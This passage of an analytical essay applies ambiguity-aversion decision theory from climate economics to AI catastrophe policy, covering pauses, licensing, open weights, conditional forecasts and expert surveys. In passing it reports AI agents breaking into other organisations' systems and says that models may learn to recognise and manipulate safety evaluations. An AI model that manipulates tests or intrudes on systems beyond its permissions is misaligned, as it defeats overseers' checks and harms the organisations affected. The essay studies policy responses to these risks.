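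*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges several omissions from its chain. The chain allows for only one powerful AI, although containing the first may do nothing to contain the next. It excludes the case of a country using AI to wage a genocidal war. It also leaves out harm from too much caution, such as a pandemic that a delayed AI might have helped to stop. One could represent Narayanan and Kapoor's view in the chain by entering low probabilities at the fourth and fifth steps, and the product might be about right. But the model would not include the speed at which institutions adapt, on which their argument depends.

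Climate sensitivity and the probability at the end of Carlsmith's chain are both single numbers, but they also differ in where they fall in the calculation. Sensitivity is an intermediate value that a planner can use to work out the temperature for any path of emissions. The probability of catastrophe is a final result that already depends on the forecaster's assumptions about what companies and governments will do. If the AI debate has a counterpart to climate sensitivity, it is more likely to be one of the intermediate steps, such as the chance that a system of a given ability will seek power, provided that both camps accept a definition.

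In principle, a planner can always make a structural dispute parametric by building a larger model that contains both structures and a switch between them. The two sides then disagree only about how the switch should be set, and the planner can represent her doubt about it with second-order weights. The study of 100 climate-economy structures does something close to this, which works because every structure accepts the same policies as inputs and produces comparable outcomes. *AI 2027* is a story and *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay, and nobody seems to have turned them into models that take the same policy and return outcomes on the same scale.

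## When the camps disagree about whether a policy helps

If someone turned both views of AI risk into models that take the same policy and return outcomes on the same scale, a planner could compare expected utility with and without a licensing law under each camp's prior. She still couldn't assume that ambiguity aversion would make her favour the law. In the climate calculations, it strengthened the case for cutting emissions, but that result depends on which models show the largest gain from the cuts.

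### Where abatement does most good

Millner and colleagues give a condition for this in Proposition 2 of their working paper. As before, a is the amount of abatement and EU_m(a) is expected utility under model m. Write EU_m′(a) for the marginal benefit, meaning the change in expected utility from a little more abatement after paying for it. The proposition has two premises:

1. Under every model, each extra unit of abatement adds less than the one before. In symbols, EU_m″(a) < 0.
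2. At every level of abatement, models with lower expected utility have a higher marginal benefit. In symbols, for any two models m and n and every a, if EU_m(a) < EU_n(a), then EU_m′(a) ≥ EU_n′(a).

If both premises hold, a planner who becomes more averse to ambiguity chooses more abatement. If the ordering in premise 2 is reversed, so that abatement helps least under the models with the lowest expected utility, she chooses less.

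At the level of abatement the planner would have chosen with less ambiguity aversion, the marginal benefits multiplied by the adjusted weights add up to zero, so the marginal benefit is positive under some models and negative under others. Under Premise 2, the models where it is positive are among those with low expected utility. More ambiguity aversion shifts weight towards those models and raises the sum above zero, so a little more abatement improves her score.

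On a graph of expected utility against abatement, premise 2 means that the models' curves never cross and that the gaps between them narrow as abatement increases. This demanding condition is sufficient for the result but not necessary, and Millner and colleagues say that real models may well satisfy neither version of it.

Climate models tend to meet this condition, at least roughly, because high climate sensitivity both lowers expected utility and makes abatement more valuable. When sensitivity is high, warming leaves people poorer, each tonne of avoided carbon dioxide prevents more warming, and the consumption it saves goes to people who need it more. The working paper illustrates this with two models. In one, emissions don't affect the climate. In the other, they cause either high damage d_H or low damage d_L, and abatement raises π(a), the probability of low damage. Abatement costs the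 same in both models, so the cost cancels out of the difference between their expected utilities, which is d_H − π(a)(d_H − d_L). With invented damages of 20 and 2, raising π from 0.2 to 0.6 narrows the gap from 16.4 to 9.2.

Yet the paper calls it an empirical question which version of the condition holds, if either does. Abatement could instead bring the least benefit when people are poorest. The most obvious cause would be its cost, since in a model where abatement is ruinously expensive, more of it makes poor people poorer.

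TranSpread's press release *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) summarises a study in which Peixin Liu and colleagues looked at each source of ambiguity separately. Without ambiguity, their best policy cuts emissions by 51.49% relative to business as usual. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity raises the cut to 56.93%, and aversion to ambiguity about damages raises it to 54.11%, but if the ambiguity is about abatement costs, the cut falls to 48.79%. These figures are numerical illustrations rather than estimates, but ambiguity about costs changes the cut about as much as ambiguity about damages does, so its effect may be harder to dismiss than Millner and colleagues suppose.

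A second example in their working paper needs a correction. Abatement there scales down a random climate impact x, which is negative when it does harm, so consumption is c₀ + (1 − b₁a)x − b₂a. Here c₀ is baseline consumption, b₁ is the effectiveness of abatement and b₂ is its cost per unit. The working paper concludes that ambiguity aversion raises abatement if abatement pays for itself on average and lowers it otherwise. Maximising the paper's own expression for the planner's score gives the reverse:

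a* = 1/b₁ − (b₁μ + b₂) / (A b₁² [σ² + (1 + ξ)σ₀²]).

In this formula μ is the average of x, A measures risk aversion, ξ is ambiguity aversion, and σ² and σ₀² are the variances within and between models. (The paper has a plus sign where the minus should be.) As ξ grows, the fraction shrinks and a* moves towards 1/b₁, the level that cancels the climate impact completely. If b₁ = b₂ = A = 1 and μ = −0.5, a unit of abatement costs twice what it saves on average. The best level is then 0.5 if the term in square brackets is 1, and 0.75 if greater ambiguity aversion raises the term to 2. The planner abates more, even though abatement loses money on average, because it insures her against the models she fears. Millner and colleagues left this example out of their 2013 article.

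### Two invented cases

To apply the condition to AI, a planner needs each camp's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with and without the policy. The figures below are invented to show what can happen. Catastrophe has a utility of −100 and its absence has a utility of 0. The policy lowers utility by the same amount in either case. The planner gives the two camps equal weight.

In case 1, the policy is an expensive safeguard that costs 6. The concerned camp expects it to cut the risk from 20% to 10%, while the skeptics put the risk at 0.1% with or without it. In case 2, the policy costs only 2, but the camps disagree about whether it lowers or raises the risk. Its supporters expect the risk to fall from 8% to 1%, while its opponents expect it to rise from 15% to 16%.

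| | Case 1, without policy | Case 1, with policy | Case 2, without policy | Case 2, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp that sees more risk | −20 | −16 | −15 | −18 |
| Camp that sees less risk | −0.1 | −6.1 | −8 | −3 |
| Average (neutral planner) | −10.05 | −11.05 | −11.5 | −10.5 |
| Lowest (maxmin planner) | −20 | −16 | −15 | −18 |
| Smooth ambiguity model, κ = 0.1 | −14.35 | −12.23 | −12.10 | −13.08 |

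A neutral planner rejects the expensive safeguard and adopts the disputed policy. A maxmin planner does the opposite in both cases, as does a planner who uses the smooth ambiguity model with the setting in the last row.

That row uses φ(U) = −exp(−κU), where a higher κ means more ambiguity aversion. Each entry is the certain utility that the planner would value as much as the uncertain one. This φ works for utilities below zero, and adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the ranking, which removes one of the two scaling problems with the power function that climate economists use. The other problem remains, because the right κ still depends on the units of utility. If catastrophe counted as −1, with costs reduced in proportion, κ would have to be 100 times larger to produce the same choices.

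The planner switches from rejecting the policy to adopting it in case 1 at a κ of about 0.027, and from adopting it to rejecting it in case 2 at about 0.047. Neither value implies extreme pessimism. At 0.047, her adjusted weight on the opponents in case 2 is about 58% without the policy and 67% with it. An ambiguity-neutral planner would also reject the policy if she gave the opponents a weight above 62.5%. Disliking ambiguity therefore has much the same effect here as giving the opponents somewhat more weight.

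In case 1, which follows the climate pattern, the camp that sees more risk also expects the policy to help more, and adopting it narrows the gap between the camps' expected utilities from 19.9 to 9.9. In case 2, the camp that sees more risk expects the policy to do harm, and adopting it widens the gap from 7 to 15.

A dispute over direction doesn't always count against a policy. Suppose the more worried camp expects the policy to lower the risk from 15% to 8%, the less worried camp expects it to raise the risk from 1% to 2%, and the policy again costs 2. The average improves from −8 to −7 and the lowest value from −15 to −10, so neutral and maxmin planners both adopt it. Their choice depends a great deal on whether the camp that expects a policy to backfire is also the one more worried about AI.

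Ambiguity aversion always favours doing nothing when the camps agree on today's risk and disagree only about what a policy would do to it, because their estimates then differ only if the planner acts. This is close to the normal situation in finance, where an investor who stays out can usually keep her money somewhere safe. Flammer, Giroux and colleagues (2025) show in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* that under quite general circumstances ambiguity deters some investments that people would make under an equivalent risk, and never has the opposite effect. But a government that declines to regulate AI keeps the existing risk, and the camps disagree about how large that risk is.

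### Whether a pause slows the right developers

The people who run Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, hold something like the view of the opponents in case 2, who fear AI more than the supporters do but still expect a safety policy to backfire. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the company replaced that policy in February 2026.

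Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. If the others carry on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to influence what happens next. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the conclusion, though the argument would be the same from someone without that interest.

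The international version of this argument is about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand China the lead. Anthropic holds that democracies have to stay ahead because the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms for it. A related worry is that a country with a short lead could use it up on an early pause and have no room to slow down when the systems become dangerous.

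Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. His December 2026 post, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

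Some people who want to slow AI development see the fear of falling behind as a danger in itself. Axios quotes the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, who compares the race to the Manhattan Project and warns that this fear could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. In his view, competition weakens safety whichever country is ahead, so the race itself has to slow.

Some of this disagreement about direction comes from different estimates of one probability. In an invented model, today's risk is 15%, and a pause lowers it to 8% if rivals follow but raises it to 17% if they don't. The pause reduces expected risk whenever the chance that rivals follow is above 2/9, or about 22%. Someone who puts that chance at 60% expects the risk to fall to 11.6%, and someone who puts it at 10% expects it to rise to 16.1%. Both could be using the same model of AI, but a planner couldn't learn that by asking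 only whether they support a pause.

The design of the pause changes these numbers too. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a version in which one company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies to Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*. He thinks Alexander's objections apply only to a cruder plan, and says Alexander admits this. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a pause under set conditions than simply to pause, because the promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence.

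An exit clause of this kind limits the harm if the opponents are right, but it may also reduce the benefit if the supporters are right. Suppose it changes case 2 so that the policy costs 1, the supporters expect a fall from 8% to 3%, and the opponents expect a rise from 15% to only 15.2%. The planner with κ = 0.1 now scores the policy at −11.86, against −12.10 for doing nothing, and adopts it. A maxmin planner still refuses, because under the opponents' prior the policy has a cost and doesn't reduce the risk.

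Katja Grace would question whether the opponents' prior deserves much weight. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that too much regulation of AI would do far less damage than too little, and that badly designed regulation would mostly slow AI down by accident, which she counts as a similar outcome. This is a good answer to people who worry about lost economic growth, but a weaker one to Anthropic's argument that a badly designed rule slows careful developers and leaves careless ones alone.

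In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Even so, one signatory commented that a bad implementation could make things worse and that the idea works only internationally.

### Licences and open models

A licensing system would partly answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because it would bind every developer in the country. The company recommends something close to this, with third parties deciding which developers have to submit an analysis of their risks and whether the arguments in it are good enough. A regulator that could also block a model when the arguments were too weak would have much the same power as a licensing authority. Careful companies would no longer fall behind careless ones at home,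 though they might still fall behind companies abroad. Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect licensing to do harm even if everyone obeys it. *AI as Normal Technology* groups it with limits on open models as "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If most of the economy depends on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them can affect much of the economy. Nonproliferation also gets harder to enforce as the cost of training falls. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic.

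Small AI companies have a more commercial objection. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), an NPR report from September, collects their complaints about a proposed industry-wide slowdown. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. A co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere adds that a freeze would make it harder for researchers and smaller labs to compete.

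These are mainly arguments about market power, made by people who stand to lose it. Market power affects the risk of catastrophe only indirectly, for example if a smaller field finds fewer flaws in its models. Concentrated power, as in the milder ending of *AI 2027*, may also be a serious harm in itself. A planner who counts only extinction as a bad outcome would leave out that harm, and would mistake a dispute about which outcomes matter for a dispute about probabilities.

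The camps disagree about open models for a different reason. A developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then run or modify it. Anthropic's protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons include filters and access controls, and the company also guards its weights against theft. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters, and publishing them gives everyone that option permanently.

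But defenders can use the same weights to look for holes in their own software, or adapt a model to detect attacks, without asking a company for permission. A limit on open models would take this away and wouldn't stop foreign developers from publishing theirs. Whether the limit reduces risk may depend on the threat. Defenders can often fix a software flaw quickly once they find it, but they can't fix the human body's vulnerability to a new pathogen that way. A planner might do better to ask each camp about cyberattacks and biological weapons separately than to ask for one figure covering both.

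In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They use limits on open models as an example of a policy that imposes heavy burdens unevenly. They could object to the limits on this ground even if they thought the limits would make people slightly safer. The smooth ambiguity model can account for a policy's burdens, but not for the idea that some estimates shouldn't count as a public reason for it.

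### Measures that both camps accept

The planner could start with the measures that help whichever camp is right. If a measure raises expected utility under every prior in the set, every rule discussed so far ranks it above doing nothing, so she wouldn't have to settle how much she dislikes ambiguity. Its average and lowest expected utilities are both higher, and because φ is increasing, so is its score in the smooth ambiguity model, whatever the second-order weights.

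*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, is the best evidence that some measures have support from both camps. Its authors wrote the two rival accounts named in the title, and the essay grew out of a two-day workshop that July. Several attendees had tried to find strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised when they failed. The essay lists policies that all its authors support. They think developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection. They also want information about safety incidents to reach the public quickly and governments to hire enough technical staff to follow what companies are doing.

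Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The joint list doesn't contradict that. Neither side had to compromise on how dangerous AI is, because each has its own reasons for wanting auditors and incident reports.

They need those separate reasons because, on the scale of the invented cases, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would pay at most 0.1 to remove it completely. The expensive safeguard in case 1 costs 60 times as much. A measure that helps under every prior therefore has to be very cheap or bring the skeptics some benefit besides preventing catastrophe. Incident reports may well do that, since they can show where AI products fail in ordinary use. The Asterisk essay argues that transparency is worth having even if very powerful AI never arrives.

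The camps can agree that a measure helps and still disagree about whether it is enough. Suppose incident reporting costs 0.04 and lowers the risk from 20% to 19% in the concerned camp's view and from 0.1% to 0.05% in the skeptics'. Both camps gain, because expected utility rises from −20 to −19.04 for the concerned camp and from −0.1 to −0.09 for the skeptics. But if the planner can choose only one measure, a maxmin planner still prefers the expensive safeguard, whose worst-case expected utility is −16, while a neutral planner prefers the reporting. If she can have both, she still has to decide about the safeguard once the reports are coming in.

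The joint essay shows the same limit. Both camps agree in it that the alignment problem is unsolved and that society needs other ways to control AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to help manage the effects of AI. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems, but expects the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on more general goals. They propose that people need to keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that rival powers need enough stability between them to make that possible. Supporters and opponents of a pause could both accept these goals and still disagree about the pause.

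Outside evaluation is also less certain to help than it seems. The joint essay warns that AI systems will often be misaligned in ways that evaluations don't detect, and Anthropic expects that models may become better at recognising and manipulating tests. An evaluation that misses a dangerous system does no direct harm if everyone remains as careful as before, but it can raise the risk if the pass leads a regulator to approve the system or a company to give it more access. Someone who expects this to happen often enough has a prior under which outside evaluation raises the risk overall, and is likely to be among the people most worried about AI, as in case 2.

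This route to harm mostly disappears if the evaluators can only delay or block a release and a pass doesn't relax any other precaution. Incident reporting carries less of this danger, since a report of a failure is hard to mistake for a certificate of safety. It could still do damage if reports that included a working attack were published before anyone had fixed the flaw, so the planner would want to ask each camp about a particular reporting rule, including who sees the reports and when.

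## Risk that depends on the policy being chosen

By asking each camp about a particular rule, the planner also avoids relying on a figure that is partly a forecast of her own behaviour. The headline figures that the camps usually publish, such as 25%, already include a guess about what governments and companies will do, and she works for one of those governments. AI catastrophe is an endogenous risk, which means its probability depends on the policy she chooses or on how people respond to forecasts of it.

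Climate economists mostly avoid this problem by entering human choices and physics separately. Millner and colleagues write DICE as a function:

DICE(S; σ(t), a(t)) = c(t).

Here S is climate sensitivity, σ(t) is the share of output that people save at time t, a(t) is the abatement rate, from 0 to 1, and c(t) is the resulting stream of consumption. The savings share is fixed at 22%. At an abatement rate of 0.4, 60% of output still contributes to emissions. A carbon tax changes a(t) but not S.

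"Business as usual" is one possible path for a(t). It rests on a guess about what governments will do, which may be wrong, but an economist can see that guess and replace it without changing the 20 densities for climate sensitivity. An economist can't do the same with a 25% estimate of AI risk that doesn't state which policies it assumes.

### Two experts who look like rivals

Write D for a catastrophe by some agreed date and r for one of the ways governments and developers might respond to the danger. The headline probability is then

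P(D) = Σ P(r) P(D | r).

P(r) is the chance of response r, P(D | r) is the chance of catastrophe if that response happens, and the sum runs over all possible responses.

In an invented example, two experts consider only two possibilities, a strong response and no strong response. They agree on what each would lead to and disagree only about politics.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a strong response | 30% | 30% |
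| Risk with a strong response | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a strong response | 10% | 90% |
| Headline probability of catastrophe | 27.2% | 4.8% |

Expert A's headline figure is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%, and expert B's is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. A's figure is almost six times B's, so a survey would probably place the two experts in opposite camps, even though they would give a planner the same answer about what a strong response would achieve.

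The headline figures can also lead her to the wrong decision. Suppose she can order the strong response, and doing so lowers utility by 20 on the scale used earlier, where catastrophe has a utility of −100. On both experts' figures, doing nothing has an expected utility of −30 and ordering the response has one of −22, so every rule discussed so far favours ordering it. If she instead treats the two headline figures as the risk of doing nothing, inaction scores −16 on average and −21.3 in the smooth ambiguity model with κ = 0.1. Both are better than −22, so she does nothing. Her mistake is to include in the score for inaction the benefits of a response that she has decided not to make.

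Two experts can also give the same overall estimate of a risk but disagree about how much the response to it matters. One might put the risk at 10% whatever anyone does. Another might put it at 18% without a strong response and 2% with one, and consider the two cases equally likely, which also averages to 10%.

Real forecasters include policy in their estimates, as did the three concerned participants who lowered theirs during the 2023 debate. In *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute describes estimating the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by imagining possible worlds, and says that nobody can imagine all of them. Each of those worlds has its own governments and companies, and readers can't tell from the final number what the forecaster assumed they would do.

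But different guesses about the response can't explain most of the gap between the camps. If the skeptics thought the risk without a strong response was 25%, they would have to be at least 99.6% sure of getting one for their overall estimate to be 0.1%. They also left that estimate unchanged when the researchers asked them to imagine a solution to the alignment problem, which suggests that they see little danger to respond to.

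### Asking for the risk under each policy

The planner can fix this by asking each expert for the chance of catastrophe under each available policy. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* recommends conditional forecasts partly because they don't require people to agree on the absolute level of risk. This works for experts A and B but less well for the camps, because halving a risk of 0.1% justifies a much smaller sacrifice than halving a risk of 20%.

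She also has to separate her own choice from everyone else's. Expert B may expect companies to protect the public without any law, in which case a law that guarantees the strong response lowers the risk only from 4.8% to 2%. For expert A, the same law lowers it from 27.2% to 2%. If r now stands for what other governments and companies do, the risk under policy a is

P(D | a) = Σ P(r | a) P(D | r, a).

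She again faces the disagreement about politics, but she can at least see it and look for evidence about it. Past treaties and broken corporate promises are some evidence about P(r | a). The earlier example depended on one of these response probabilities, the chance that rivals follow a pause. Experiments on AI models bear more on P(D | r, a).

The smooth ambiguity model can handle this without modification, because it needs only an expected utility for each policy under each prior. A policy can raise that expected utility by changing outcomes or by changing their probabilities, as abatement did in the two-model example from Millner and colleagues. The requirement that priors not depend on the policy still lets an expert's prior assign a different risk to each policy. It means only that the planner has to fix the set of experts and their second-order weights before she compares policies.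 If she gave the skeptics more weight whenever someone proposed a pause, her judgment of who was right about AI would depend on the policy she was considering.

The question has to describe a specific policy. "Risk if governments regulate AI" could refer to a reporting rule in one country or a worldwide ban on training large models. A usable question would specify the rule, its start date and duration, the countries it covers, and whether other governments are free to respond.

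The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, does part of this already. Its forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A planner can use them for the case in which nobody slows down, but she would need a second forecast from the project for the case in which governments intervene. If someone who expects a pause gives a later date for superintelligence, part of the difference can come from that expectation rather than from a disagreement about technology.

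### When a conditional forecast misleads

Suppose the planner finds from her conditional forecasts that catastrophe is more likely if governments pause AI development than if they don't. Governments may be more likely to pause when they have seen something frightening, and whatever frightened them could be what raises the risk, so she can't conclude from the forecasts alone that pauses are dangerous.

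*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates this with an election. Someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer could be yes even if a Democratic victory does the economy no harm, because an economy that is already bad in 2026 might lead voters to choose the Democrats and might stay bad into 2027.

The same thing can happen with a pause. In the hypothetical example below, AI is either dangerous or fairly safe, and a pause halves the risk either way. Governments see some of the warning signs, so they pause much more often when AI is dangerous.

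| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the case | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 20% | 1% |

Governments pause in 45% of cases, and AI is dangerous in eight out of nine of those. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 17.9% given a pause and 8.9% without one. A perfectly accurate conditional forecast makes pausing appear to double the risk.

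For a decision, the planner needs the causal forecast,

P(D | do(a)) = Σ P(z) P(D | a, z),

where z is the condition that affects both the policy and the outcome, here whether AI is dangerous. The notation do(a) means that someone sets the policy to a regardless of z. The conditional forecast uses P(z | a) in place of P(z), and this is where the error comes from. With the causal formula, a planner who always pauses faces a risk of 10.5%, and one who never does faces 21%.

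Climate sensitivity doesn't depend on the policy being chosen. A government might introduce a carbon tax because it has learned that sensitivity is high, but an economist who runs DICE with and without the tax uses the same probability densities for sensitivity both times.

The researchers Alexander spoke to at the Forecasting Research Institute think forecasters could build a causal forecast from conditional ones by adding more variables. In the election example, they would ask separately about cases where the economy was already bad and cases where it was good. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI forecasting system might need only a little more computing to cover them. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies that show how well it works.

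The forecaster has to choose the right variables. If governments react to secret evidence that the forecaster leaves out, the bias remains. Holding fixed a variable that the policy changes causes a different error. A pause is supposed to stop developers from training more powerful models, so a forecast that holds the power of next year's models fixed will miss much of the pause's effect.

It is also hard to test whether anyone is good at predicting a policy's effects. A prediction market can refund bets on a policy that isn't adopted, but it can't settle them, because nobody can observe what would have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect directly. It is unclear how far skill at predicting outcomes in *Freeciv*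 carries over to predicting the effects of licensing laws.

About a year before Alexander's post, the institute found that AI forecasters were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts told him that AI forecasters still seemed worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters. AI may also be unusually hard to forecast. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts deny that there is anything to explain.

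### Expert estimates with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' judgments of AI risk under two different assumptions about policy. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

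The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments continue their existing practices without additional measures against AI risk, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it.

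| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophic harm with existing practices | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

With existing practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigation, only five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

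These figures aren't comparable with those of the concerned and skeptical camps, because a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, and either is far short of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 24 probabilities into an overall risk, since the same events could cause several of the catastrophes.

Still, the design removes much of the problem with headline figures, because experts who disagree about whether governments will act can agree on what would happen if they did. Average expected severity also fell for all 24 risks, which suggests that the experts treated mitigation as a cause of lower risk rather than as a sign that something had gone wrong.

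However, the second assumption is too vague to stand for a policy. Saeri and colleagues kept it short because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages of measures. One may have thought of voluntary testing and another of strict licensing, and a government couldn't enact the average of the two.

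The size of each fall also doesn't show how well mitigation works on that risk. The largest falls were among risks that started high, which may be easier to reduce, may already have measures under way, or may have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell these explanations apart, and they didn't ask which measures would work or what those would cost. The wording may also have pushed answers towards less harm, because few people will predict more harm from efforts that the question calls pragmatic and cost-effective.

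The estimated risk from competitive dynamics, in which rival developers or states race ahead and release unsafe systems, had the steepest fall in the table, from 16.6% to 7%. But competition is also one of the main reasons companies might not make the effort. Under the second assumption, the experts suppose that companies and governments have at least partly overcome this obstacle. The 7% doesn't account for the chance that they won't, so a planner can't treat it as the risk after she passes a law.

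For the ambiguity calculation, she would also need each expert's pair of answers. The average risk estimate can fall even if a minority of experts expect mitigation to make things worse. Whether ambiguity aversion favours a policy depends on which experts expect this and how much risk they see without the policy. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could at least check whether the experts who gave the highest estimates also expected the greatest benefit.

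### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the risk it describes. If a frightening estimate persuades governments to act, the risk falls, and the estimate turns out too high. A reassuring estimate may persuade them to wait.

The example of experts A and B illustrates this if governments respond to published risk estimates. Suppose that the chance of a strong response is twice the published estimate q, up to a maximum of 100%. The risk after publication is then 30% minus 28 percentage points times the chance of a strong response, or 0.30 − 0.56q. If A publishes 27.2%, the chance of a strong response rises to 54.4% and the risk falls to 14.8%. If B publishes 4.8%, the chance of a strong response is only 9.6% and the risk is 27.3%. Each forecast leads to a risk closer to the rival's estimate than to the forecast itself. The only estimate that remains correct after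 publication is 19.2%, where q equals 0.30 − 0.56q.

A forecast can also increase the risk it describes. If one government reads that superintelligence is three years away and that whoever builds it first will dominate the world, it may decide to race. Its rivals then have a reason to race too, and safety work suffers. *AI 2027* is meant as a warning, but a reader who worries more about China than about misaligned AI could take it as an argument for going faster.

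In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training over the summer, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. Anyone who gave a headline probability of catastrophe that January had to assume something, if only by default, about whether events like these would happen.

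The dates alone don't show that risk forecasts caused the pauses or the signatures. The two companies paused after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which would have been reason enough without any forecast of extinction. Some of the signatories may have had published risk estimates in mind, and others may have been reacting to what they saw at work.

Such responses also make forecasters harder to judge afterwards. If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, some people will cite this as proof that the slowdown worked, and others as proof that there was never much danger. Nobody can then test a forecast that the chance of catastrophe was 30% without a strong response, although the forecast may have been useful when the decision was made.

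### The climate dispute over scenario probabilities

Climate science avoids endogenous risk only in part of its work. Warming in 2100 depends on climate sensitivity and also on how much carbon dioxide people emit by then, which is as much a matter of human choice as the future of AI. In Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider breaks emissions down into four factors, using an identity from Yoichi Kaya:

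emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (carbon / energy).

No experiment can settle what any of these will be in 2100. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore published a set of scenarios instead of a forecast. In one of them, A1FI, a rich world keeps burning fossil fuels, and carbon dioxide triples by 2100. A1T has the same kind of economic growth with cleaner technology, and carbon dioxide only doubles. A third, B1, describes a more equal world that uses less energy and material. According to Schneider, almost all the scenario writers defended calling the six main ones "equally sound", and the panel gave no view on which was more likely.

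In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature* in May 2001, Schneider (2001) argued that combating global warming required an assessment of how likely it was. Two months later, also in *Nature*, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, disagreed. They argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely.

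In his later account, Schneider argued that politicians have to weigh climate change against housing, security and clean water, and can't do so without some idea of the odds. If scientists won't provide probabilities, he said, politicians will guess what scientists think. He also thought it absurd to treat the scenarios equally. He used to ask his audiences whether the egalitarian B1 world was more probable than A1FI, and of the thousands who answered by a show of hands, no more than half a dozen thought it was.

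When colleagues objected that a social future is unknowable, he asked why they weren't all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. His answer was that people know the odds of an impact, about one in 100 million a year. The comparison is poor because his colleagues were objecting to probabilities for human choices, which don't affect an asteroid's orbit. The odds of an impact resemble climate sensitivity more than they resemble emissions.

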